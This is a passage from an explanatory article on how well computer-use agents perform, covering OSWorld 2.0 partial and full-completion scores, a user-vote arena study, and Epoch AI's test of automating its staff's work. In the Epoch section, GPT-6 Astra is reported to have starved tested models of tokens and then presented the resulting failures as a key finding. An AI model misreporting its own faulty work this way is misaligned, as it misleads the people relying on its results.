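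These results don't contradict the low scores on OSWorld 2.0, because the tasks differ. OpenAI describes the GDPval tasks as "well-specified", whereas the requirements in OSWorld 2.0 are spread across several programs and sometimes change partway through a task. In Toolathlon, the model uses software through tools and APIs, so it doesn't have to operate the screen. GPT-5.4 could be good at writing a budget and still fail to collect the right figures from six websites.

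### Are newer models close to solving OSWorld 2.0?

OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not its 20.6%. OpenAI also used a revised version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access.

The 65.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial score on the same subset. In latency simulations, which estimate how long the work would take, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Both times are shorter than the human median of 1.6 hours, but that median is for completing the whole task, and the models left many tasks unfinished.

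Partial scores are much more common than binary ones in companies' announcements. Steel.dev lists both where it can:

| System | Tested by | Completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.25% | 73.0% | Agent built by Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |
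| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | – | 70.5% | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 69.2% | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500 steps, batched actions |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 65.7% | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 500 steps |

Snorkel AI and Simular both helped to create the benchmark, but Snorkel tested other companies' models, so its results are the closest in the table to an outside check. Its results also suggest that the choice of tasks matters only moderately. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score was three points higher on the offline tasks than in Snorkel's run, and Claude Opus 5's was about two points higher in a similar comparison.

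Systems have improved since June even by the stricter measure. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5, which was three months older, although changes to the benchmark may account for some of the difference. OpenAI's launch table has no binary score for GPT-6 Astra. Other systems with partial scores from 67% to 78% completed between 28% and 42% of the tasks, so about a third would be plausible for Astra.

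Steel.dev's list has no scores for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names computer use among the improvements in November's release. Each company's previous model was already well ahead of June's best, so 20.6% is too low as a description of what agents can do now.

### When users choose the tasks

OSWorld and its successor both test agents on tasks that researchers wrote in advance. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user writes the task instead, after picking Windows or Ubuntu and setting up the desktop with files or websites. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical virtual machines. The user compares recordings of their work, votes for the better agent and marks whether each result is correct.

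The researchers analyzed 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ are the ratings of agents A and B, the model's estimate of the chance that a user prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*ᵦ − *E*ₐ) ÷ 400)).

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167, and OpenAI's Operator was fourth with 1,064. The 103-point gap means users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time.

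Some rankings differed from those on fixed benchmarks. Operator and a competitor, UI-TARS-1.5, scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two web tests, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, but users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to either. CoAct-1, a framework that can write code, beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 17 points on OSWorld-Verified. But on the users' tasks, people marked 41.8% of CoAct-1's results correct, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

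CoAct-1 took part in only 110 votes, so its figure is imprecise. Still, Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or used it badly on unfamiliar tasks, which likely explains the reversal. When the researchers split 1,000 tasks by how closely they resembled OSWorld's, the order of the agents changed again, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the similar ones. Developers may improve an agent on a benchmark's type of task without improving it as much on others.

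Users cared most about correctness, but they also gave credit for useful partial progress, recovering from mistakes and asking sensible questions. OSWorld-Verified scores largely leave these out.

User votes have their own weaknesses. Most participants were paid, and people who have to invent a task for a study may not choose one they would really delegate. They may also miss errors that a script would catch. Three people independently reviewed a sample of 100 attempts, and their agreement on correctness was fairly good, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

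The agents in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5. The results can't show where GPT-5.4 would rank, but they are a reason to doubt that its one-point lead over GPT-5.3-Codex, or its 2.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6, would hold on users' own tasks.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that reviewed OSWorld-Verified, tested models on jobs its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each met 65% of the requirements on average.

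The group regards 65% of the tasks as failures because it would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 studied examples of Epoch's graphics and produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

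The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. This gap resembles the one between OSWorld's short tasks and OSWorld 2.0, though Epoch's test covers a model's work in general rather than its use of a mouse and keyboard.

Newer models haven't changed the overall conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI ability. GPT-5.4 is more than eight months older than GPT-6.2 Astra and would be very unlikely to meet the standard.

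Epoch is a small research organization whose work isn't typical of office jobs. Its standard is also strict, since a model can save time even if it misses some requirements. One task became easy enough to drop from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
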